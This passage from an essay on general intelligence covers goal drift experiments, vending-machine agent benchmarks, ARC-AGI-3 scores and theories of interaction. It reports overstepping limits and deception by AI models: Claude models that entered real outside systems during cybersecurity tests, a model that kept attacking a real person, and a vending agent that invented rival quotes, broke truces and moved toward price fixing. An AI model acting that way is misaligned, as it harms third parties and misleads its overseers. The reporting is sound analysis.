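| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The agent's goal is for the dial always to finish at 1. It can reach 1 from 1, 4 and 7. From 2, 5 and 8 it can always reach 2, and from 3, 6 and 9 it can always reach 3. So it can reduce nine outcomes to three, but no fewer.

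No strategy can reduce the number of possible outcomes below three. With nine disturbances and only three responses, the agent must use some response for at least three of the disturbances. The outcomes in each column of the table are all different, so those disturbances lead to at least three outcomes. In general, if each response gives a different outcome for each disturbance, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. To hold the dial at a single position, the agent needs nine responses, such as turning it zero to eight places.

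Besides having enough responses, an agent has to match them to the disturbances. An agent that chose among nine turns at random could leave the dial in any position. In simulations that Seth describes, agents evolved to vary their responses about as much as their environment varied. The differences between the agents disappeared, which suggests that a particular response suited each condition.

The law assumes that disturbances reach the thing the agent is trying to protect, which is often untrue in everyday cases. A refrigerator's insulated walls keep out most of the kitchen's temperature changes, so its thermostat has far fewer to correct. The law also assumes that no single response suits several disturbances. But washing your hands with soap removes many kinds of germ, even if you don't know which ones you have picked up. If the dial had a reset button that always returned it to 1, one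 response would be enough. A goal may also tolerate some variation. Heart rate can change a good deal without harm, and an agent that was content with 1, 2 or 3 would need only three turns of the dial.

How one counts responses also matters. A thermostat can only turn a heater on or off, but if it can switch once a minute, it has 2^60 possible patterns in an hour, or about a billion billion. That is how such a simple device can handle many different days.

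Ashby's law supports part of premise 3. Where the law's conditions hold, an agent whose actions never vary can't keep an outcome steady. But variation doesn't always require feedback in the sense of observations that depend on what the agent has already done. If the driver hears about the closed road on the radio before she leaves, she can choose another route straight away. Feedback becomes necessary when an agent can't observe a disturbance directly and has to work from its effects, as a thermostat does when it measures the temperature and knows nothing about windows. (The good regulator theorem, which Ashby later proved with Roger Conant, is a separate result about whether a regulator must be a model of what it regulates.)

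Language-model agents usually have a wide enough variety of possible responses. An assistant that can write any hundred-word email, for example, has more possible responses than any company has customers. The difficulty is choosing the right response, and continuing to do so after hundreds of steps.

### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this difficulty by having language models manage investments in a simulated financial firm. In the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, they told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The stocks that served one goal didn't serve the other. Over thirty simulated quarters, the models read news reports and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to change. The researchers called moving away from the assigned goal *goal drift*. They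 measured it as the fall, under this pressure, in the share of the budget that a model put into stocks that served its assigned goal. A model that put in 80% without the pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2.

Each test ran twenty times on four models of the period. When the prompt simply told them to maximise profits, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When it told them to minimise emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Much of this drift disappeared when the prompt added that this was their only goal and that they should completely ignore the other.

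That last result makes the first ones hard to interpret. A fund manager who keeps getting worried emails from the fund's stakeholders might reasonably think the job has changed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no standard criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after receiving new intelligence.

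This excuse is less plausible in a harder test. Under the system prompt, the models had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then minimise emissions and sell their high-emission stocks. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks for the new goal after the switch, even when it had spent 64 quarters buying the wrong ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Most of the models did worse at selling their old stocks than at buying new ones.

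Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the models' context. A long stretch of one repeated token (a word or part of a word) generally caused much less drift than the original context, which suggests that distance from the instructions was not the only cause. But when the researchers replaced a model's earlier replies with meaningless strings, models already prone to drift tended to drift more as the strings accumulated. This suggests that they were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

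If keeping a goal means adjusting actions when conditions change, a model that only copies what it did last quarter isn't keeping its goal, though it will appear to for as long as that action is still right. We can tell the difference only when the goal requires a different action.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, using strongly worded instructions. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift over thirty quarters of pressure. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for thirty quarters and had each of the other models take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, and in a harder version of the takeover only GPT-5.1 did.

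These models are no longer the latest, so their ranking matters less than the design of the tests. An agent that takes over a badly managed fund has a new starting point, and several models that had kept the goal from the beginning couldn't return to it from there. In Nagel's terms, they had less plasticity than the first test suggested. This is a serious weakness because agents in ordinary use will often inherit half-finished work.

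### Accepting a new goal

The ability to keep a goal can conflict with the ability to accept a new one. An assistant that kept its task whatever happened would ignore a manager who cancelled it, while one that adopted every goal it read about would abandon its task when an email mentioned a different goal.

Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, made the second ability their criterion of general intelligence. They call it "work on command". Suppose a factory system is assembling one product. Its owner tells it to stop immediately, gives it the specification of another product along with a few new tools, and lists the defects it must avoid. A system works on command if it can respond to such changes at any time, whether they concern its task or its surroundings, and can reuse what it knows from earlier tasks with little effort. (The criterion is about goals that other people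 set, and whether a general intelligence needs goals of its own is a separate question.)

Steunebrink and colleagues argued that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, could not meet this criterion. They assumed that a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, stay fixed once training has set them. They concluded that the deployed system "cannot accommodate change" in its task or a large change in its inputs unless somebody retrains it.

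This has turned out to be false as a claim about all deployed learned models. In one of their tests, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for fifteen quarters, then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, without announcing the change or retraining the models. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched at once, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers did so in most runs. A language model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed because it also depends on the text in front of the model, which can include a new specification, a list of tools or the result of the last action.

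Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, consistently kept to the old goal. Some models also still have difficulty with the part of the criterion about reusing knowledge. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running a network of vending machines that tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. The simulator rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and the same repair, although it had a notebook in which it could have recorded the lesson. So the claim that deployed models can't respond to change is wrong, but the weaker claim that they often fail to learn anything lasting from it has some support. None of these tests involved a real assembly line with physical deadlines, the setting that Steunebrink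 and colleagues cared about most.

### Staying on course for months

Unlike drift experiments, some tests don't pressure the model with a rival goal but run for a long time. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. A model began with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Each job is easy, but a run could last for hundreds of simulated days.

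Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. The one person who tried the task, for five hours, finished with $844. But all the models had runs that collapsed. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so the model couldn't stock the machine. It wrongly concluded that the business had failed and announced that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and when a model's working memory filled up.

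Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs, which made it, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. In a competitive variant, several models run machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in that variant in the summer of 2026, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because rivals take customers and push down prices.

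An October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues has a better baseline. An agent started with 40,000 yuan and managed twenty vending machines for 180 simulated days, with a shared warehouse, 1,372 products to choose from, and a charge for every visit to a machine. The baseline was a simple program that set stock levels from the last thirty days of sales, restocked once a week and adjusted prices by trial. It finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it, averaging 309,000 over three runs, but the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

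All fifteen runs by language models made money, so the models kept pursuing the goal, but they did so inefficiently. One kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, even though the warehouse already held more than two thousand units of one of them. In thirteen runs, assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on, but conditions had also changed by then, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the models failed to learn. The simple program shows that premise 3 can also be true of narrow systems, because it adjusts to feedback and keeps its goal but can only run vending machines.

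An agent can also keep working on a task without finishing it. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items from software projects, and used a separate program to check them. The agents completed many of the 50-item tasks, but when the target was 100, they succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition.

The most encouraging result on keeping a goal comes from *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), in which agents built three-dimensional computer games from only a written specification and some reference images. A typical game took several hours and about a thousand tool calls. A language model judged whether actions sampled from each run still served the task, and between 96% and 100% did. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its original plan in about 9% of its actions in the last quarter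 of a run, but every sampled action still served the goal. Most of the departures were work approved after the agent wrote the plan. Changing the plan while keeping the goal is what plasticity should look like, although the judge, also a language model, could share the agents' blind spots.

Even so, the best system scored only 65 out of 100 in tests of whether its games met the specification. The systems differed most clearly in how they checked their work. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra did about equally well in those tests, but human players, who didn't know which system had made which game, strongly preferred GPT-6 Astra's. Kimi K3 had mostly checked its code without running the game, while GPT-6 Astra had mostly built the game and tested it, which can reveal problems such as a camera pointing the wrong way. The two systems differ in many other respects, so this is only a correlation, but it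 fits the idea that feedback from the environment matters even when an agent keeps its goal.

### When a goal should give way

In another simulation by Menon and colleagues, it is far from clear that a higher score for keeping the goal is better. The models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room queue. Messages from the administration and patient deaths pressured them to drift from this goal. Anyone in critical condition had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models kept to their instructions. The researchers correctly counted this as resistance to drift, but a doctor who did the same would be behaving terribly.

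Some goal drift seems to come from conflicts between values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents increasingly broke their instructions when pressured with appeals to a safety-related value such as security or privacy. Breaking instructions for these reasons can be good, but an attacker could use the same appeals to manipulate the agents.

Models can also keep a goal but ignore the limits on how to pursue it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5, the most profitable model in the vending competition, invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke eleven truces with its competitors. It recognised at one point that fixing prices might be illegal, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

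Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly continued their tasks. It found no attempt at concealment.

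The false briefing may not be the whole explanation. After a separate incident in one of its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, replayed the scenario and truthfully told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how far the improvement would carry over to real situations.

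When an agent discovers that a target is real, its goal is as easy to achieve as before, but it should no longer pursue it. The discovery is therefore not a perturbation, and persistence and plasticity don't help, because they only correct for things that get in the way of a goal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that long-running tests include tasks that an agent should cancel. The "work on command" criterion covers some of these cases, since it requires a system to respect new constraints as well as new goals. But in the factory example the owner states the constraints, whereas the models in Anthropic's incidents would have had to recognise for themselves that they should stop.

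## General competence and success on controlled problems

In the cybersecurity incidents, nobody had told the models when to stop. A chess program never has this difficulty, because the rules list every legal move and nothing that happens during a game can make winning the wrong thing to do. Chess is a *controlled* problem, meaning one with these features:

- The rules stay the same.
- Someone gives the agent its goal.
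- The agent can see everything relevant.
- There is a clean way to score the result.
- Nothing outside the problem interferes.

Other problems have some of these features and lack others:

| | Fixed rules | Goal given | Full information | Clean score | No interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driving to a sister's house | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
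| Office with changing refund rules | No | Partly | No | Rarely | No |

(An opponent's moves in Go don't count as interference, because they are part of the problem. A child knocking over the board would count.)

A controlled problem can still be extremely hard. People had played Go for more than two thousand years before programs found better ways to play it. Proving a theorem from agreed axioms is also a controlled problem, and the Riemann hypothesis went unproved from 1859 until 2026, when Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

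Both narrow and general systems can succeed at a controlled problem. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter compare Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him at chess in 1997. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had done a lot of work on it. The two players' results under the normal rules don't show this difference, so we have to change the problem to see it.

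### Legg and Hutter's measure

If general competence is competence across many environments, one way to measure it is to add up an agent's results in all of them. Legg and Hutter do this for every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all these environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a K of 10 counts 2^20 times as much as one with a K of 30, or about a million times.

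Some environments must have more weight than others, since infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight and still give a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider a preference for simple explanations part of intelligence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

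An intelligent choice can still turn out badly. Suppose a stranger points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. After twelve rounds, any sensible person would say yes again. Yes is still the intelligent answer even if the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who says it in round thirteen. Legg and Hutter therefore judge an agent by its results over many environments, where intelligent choices should succeed on average.

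However, the measure gives much more weight to simpler environments. Suppose agent A scores 0.1 more than agent B in a single ten-bit environment, while B scores 0.9 more than A in each of a hundred thousand thirty-bit environments. If they score equally everywhere else, A is more intelligent by this measure.

This measure therefore gives little support to the view that general intelligence requires complex environments. Because the weights have a finite sum, all the environments above some level of complexity together add almost nothing to the score. An agent prepared only for a long but finite list of simple environments could come as close as you like to the best possible score and still be hopeless in an office. Any agent we could actually build may need a general method of learning to score that well, and this method may help in the office too, but that depends on how agents work and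 isn't guaranteed by the formula.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the score as a theoretical definition unsuitable for testing real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests favouring environments that a computer can simulate quickly over those with short programs.

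Another objection is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the program for a chess environment would be very short, so chess would get a large weight. Legg and Hutter's earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, answers that switching languages changes K by at most a constant, however complex the environment, so we can pick one language and keep to it. But K is an exponent in the formula. If the constant is 100 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of 2^100, which could reverse almost any ranking. Jan Leike and Hutter later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that a suitable choice of language can bring any computable agent as close as you like to the top score.

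*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to define K using the universal computer with the fewest internal states. This would stop people from picking a language that favours their preferred agent. But it isn't obvious that the smallest universal computer would weight environments sensibly.

Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) also averages over environments and goals, but weights them by how much they matter in the world where the agent has to operate. An office could then count for far more than any ten-bit toy environment. This makes general intelligence relative, since one agent could be more general than another in offices and less general on coral reefs. That seems acceptable, because a choice of programming language also favours some environments over others, only less openly.

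### Narrow systems in changed conditions

A more practical test is to change a problem slightly and see how well the same system performs. Researchers did this with the video game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. By 2015 DeepMind had a learning method that could master Breakout and dozens of other Atari games. The method was fairly general, but it produced a separate, narrow network for each game.

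Kansky and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained networks on ordinary Breakout and then changed the game without retraining them. They moved the paddle slightly closer to the bricks in one version and put an unbreakable wall in the middle of the screen in another. A person might hardly notice the higher paddle, but the networks' scores fell sharply. The researchers' own system, which learned rules about how objects affect one another, did much better. It was given a list of the objects on the screen, but the ordinary networks still did badly when given the same information.

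The networks had acted, observed the results and adjusted an enormous number of times during training. So even a lot of interaction doesn't produce general competence if the environment never varies. In ordinary Breakout, a rule that works at only one paddle height earns as many points as an understanding of paddles would.

In Go, an opponent can create unfamiliar conditions without breaking any rules. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Amateurs could easily beat the new program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Its most effective strategy was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. One of the researchers, an amateur, learned to win the same way without a computer's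 help.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this repair along with repeated training against new attackers and a different type of network. The three repairs stopped some known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

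KataGo's attackers could practise against a frozen copy of it as often as they liked, and human champions might also have weaknesses that show up only under that kind of study. But a champion who lost the same way three times would become suspicious, whereas KataGo didn't learn between games. These programs are now old, and their failures tell us little about how a current language model would handle something new.

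### Training on varied tasks

Training on many different games might produce broader systems than training on one unchanging game. DeepMind tested this in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment that generates landscapes and games automatically. A game might require the player to put a purple sphere near a yellow pyramid, or to stay out of an opponent's sight. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind's agents trained on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They could then play some games they hadn't trained on, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When they had no ready solution, they often moved objects around until something worked.

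DeepMind described a successor called AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). In AdA's version of XLand, hidden rules determined what happened when two objects touched, for example whether they disappeared or turned into a different object. AdA had several attempts at each new task and used what it discovered in the early attempts to do better in later ones, improving about as quickly as human players. Its weights stayed fixed during these attempts, so the learning took place in its memory of recent events. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on unfamiliar tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million.

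This was good early evidence that varied environments produce wider competence. But the same generator made the training tasks and most of the test tasks, so both shared the same physics, controls and kinds of object. AdA could adapt to new rules about spheres and pyramids, but it couldn't have done a task outside that simulated world, such as processing a refund.

### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* tries to avoid this overlap between training and testing. Its designers made each of the 135 games by hand and deliberately made the 110 private games unlike the 25 public ones. They also took it as a sign that two games were too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

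The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine discoveries from earlier ones.

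Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two people completed on their first attempt. Except on the opening levels, a player who chose actions at random should win no more than once in 10,000 tries.

For each level that an AI completes, the score is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions that the AI took and h is the number that a typical successful person took. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking is free. There is a small bonus for using fewer actions than the person, but it can't make up for unfinished levels. Later levels also count more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so an agent that finishes only the first three can't score more than 6/15, or 40%.

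A perfect score is well above what most people achieve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The average can be this low because h is based only on people who completed the level, while an unfinished level scores zero.

Apart from its hidden rules and goals, ARC-AGI-3 is a largely controlled problem. It has a clear score, and nothing in a game happens until the player acts.

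### The same model with two scores

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Scores rose very quickly after that:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup suited to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |

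The GPT-6 Astra scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal gives both scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the lower score for Claude Fable 5.2, which an earlier report put at 79%. The higher Fable score is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup but lists the score alongside the higher scores for the other models.

OpenAI had found one cause of the gap in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the setup dropped the oldest parts too. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarised old material when space ran out. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed about a sixth as much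 output.

The two setups differed in how much the agent could remember of what it had seen and concluded, but the games responded to its actions in the same way under both. This supports a point that premise 3 leaves unstated, that adjusting to feedback over hundreds of steps also takes memory.

GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. Under the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers selected. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even the one with no extra reasoning. Much of the extra effort under the standard setup probably went into repeating earlier reasoning.

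ARC Prize wants a standard setup so that it can compare models from different companies fairly, and believes a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. Special setups also deserve suspicion because they can contain human knowledge about the games. Researchers at Duke University built software to help models with three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

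However, the setup that preserves a model's reasoning isn't specific to these games, and an agent's memory is part of the agent. So the 100% score is the better guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in such games. The 70.3% score better reflects how well it performs when it has to rely on its own notes.

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI models to need many more actions than people even when they won. GPT-6 Astra kept track of each game in a compact shorthand that it made up as it went along, recording where objects were, what they did and which moves it planned. By contrast, the winning program in an early trial in 2025 relied on brute-force search, trying many actions in the hope of finding a winning combination, and scored 12.58%.

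### Uneven competence

A perfect score on unfamiliar games does not imply equal skill at other tasks. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong tested it.

*Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on OpenAI's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates that its coding agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March.

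These figures don't fit very well with a pattern in which AI does well on controlled tasks and badly on the rest. Monitoring a training run means watching a process that can go wrong at any time. Code that runs models is at least partly controlled, since engineers can measure its speed and correctness. The agents may struggle with the code because it has to work with so many other parts of a large system, but we can't tell from the success rates alone.

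*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes another kind of unevenness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to tell what the user wanted. The model does work out the hidden goal of every game in ARC-AGI-3, but there a player who reaches the goal of a level finds out immediately, because the next level starts. A model that misunderstands a request may get no signal at all.

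### What interactive tests reveal

On the evidential reading, a system has to interact with complex environments to show that it has general intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) gave one reason to prefer interactive tests. Ordinary intelligence tests are static, meaning they consist of separate problems and measure what someone already knows and can do, so a person who learns very quickly but has had little schooling may do badly on them. In a dynamic test, the examiner gives feedback after each problem, and the person has to use it to solve the next one. Psychologists rarely use dynamic tests because they take so much of an examiner's time and leave more room for bias, but a computer can act as the examiner when machines are tested.

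Dynamic tests can also expose a success that came from a misunderstanding. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions. It acted on the mistaken idea that clicking teleported its character, but the level was forgiving enough that this didn't matter. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. If the test had ended after one level, Opus 4.7 would have seemed to understand the game. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout and wasted its moves as a result.

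In these cases, though, the researchers also read the models' descriptions of what they were doing. These descriptions showed the wrong theory about clicking on the first level, before the second level exposed it. So reading a model's descriptions can reveal a misunderstanding before the model fails. Watching for failure may be more dependable, since a model's account of its reasoning can be incomplete or missing. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so the researchers had to run it again in a special mode.

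In July 2026, fixed puzzles certainly failed to reveal a difference between two models. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation's previous set of fixed puzzles, and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%. On the interactive ARC-AGI-3, their order reversed and the gap widened, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 30.2% and GPT-5.6 scoring 7.8%. Some of this difference was due to the setup that discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a dispute about whether the setup also lacked features that Claude had. The interactive test revealed a weakness in the combination of model and memory. A single fixed puzzle is unlikely to show this weakness because solving it requires remembering little.

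Success on ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence for general intelligence than failure was against it. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the model's result impressive but denied that it proved general intelligence. He predicted many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize agrees that the result doesn't establish AGI. The benchmark's games always respond to the same actions in the same way, and each has a definite end, so they don't test whether an agent can cope when, for example, a manager changes the refund period halfway through the day.

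Developers can prepare models for interactive tests, as they can for fixed ones. After Claude Opus 5 did much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, on ARC-AGI-3, the researcher Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that the improvement was much smaller there. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 described the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the people behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

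To interpret a score, we therefore need to know how the system became able to play. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built for the ARC Prize competition that runs on a single graphics card. It tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and keeps files of those it has confirmed and rejected. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored under the standard setup, though the test conditions were different. The agent adapts to games it has never seen, but its designer chose its methods knowing what kind of game to expect. A similar score from a model that nobody had prepared for such games would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence, even if the two played exactly alike.

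## What makes an interaction meaningful

Even a thermostat interacts with its surroundings, so anyone who thinks general intelligence requires interaction has to say which kind counts. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several conditions. From roughly the weakest to the strongest, they are:

- *Influence*: the agent's actions change what it observes later.
- *Response*: those later observations change what it does next.
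- *Goal*: some outcomes are better or worse for the agent's goal.
- *Grounding*: the agent's internal states have a real connection to the things they are about.
- *Situatedness*: the agent has a causal model of its own sensing and acting, and updates it.
- *Self-maintenance*: the agent's goals are its own and bear on its survival.

### Feedback loops and goals

In its weakest sense, "interaction" requires only influence. A security camera that pans on a timer has that influence, since every turn changes the picture. But the camera doesn't respond to what it records, and it turns the same way whether the car park is empty or someone is breaking into a car.

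The camera lacks response. An agent with both influence and response is in a *feedback loop*, which premise 3 of the four-step argument requires because an agent outside such a loop can't adjust to the results of its actions. But a feedback loop can have no aim. For example, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the speaker's sound, which comes out louder and enters the microphone again, building into a howl. The howl is neither a success nor a failure for the equipment.

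The goal condition rules this out, because without a goal, "adjusting" would just mean changing. Kugele and Franklin similarly deny autonomy to an agent that picks its actions at random, however well it senses its surroundings. But they don't require the agent to represent its goal. A program that learns from rewards qualifies even if it only learns which actions tend to work and never estimates how good a situation is.

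A thermostat has influence, response and, just about, a goal, yet it is nowhere near generally intelligent. It has only one goal and one kind of observation, which is enough to explain why it is narrow, so the example doesn't show that these conditions are too weak. An interaction can be meaningful and still be narrow, just as a child who knows only one tune is really playing the piano.

### Symbol grounding

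Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition you looked up would only give you more unfamiliar characters to look up. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, thinks this would be difficult but perhaps possible for someone who already speaks another language, and impossible for someone with no first language. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, but they rely on their own language and their knowledge of the world.

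The *symbol grounding problem* is the question of how symbols can mean anything to a system that can connect them only to other symbols. Harnad argued that the symbols in a conventional computer program, like the words in a book, have meaning because people understand them.

In his solution, a system would first form internal copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. It would then learn which features distinguish horses from similar animals, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. After that, it could learn some words from descriptions alone. For example, if it could already recognise horses and stripes, it could learn "zebra" from the sentence "A zebra is a horse with stripes."

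Kugele and Franklin's requirement that a general intelligence be "intentional" is a version of this condition. They gave BERT, a language model from 2018, as an example of a system that fails it. BERT trained on more than three billion words and beat human experts on some language tasks, but they denied that it knew what any sentence meant. They thought it would also need experiences, such as images or sounds, to go with at least some of its words before it could be intentional.

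However, most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any. Their words are still about uranium because they learned those words from other people, some of whom had handled it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use this example to argue that language models' words could be about the world in the same way, since the people who wrote the models' training text had interacted with it.

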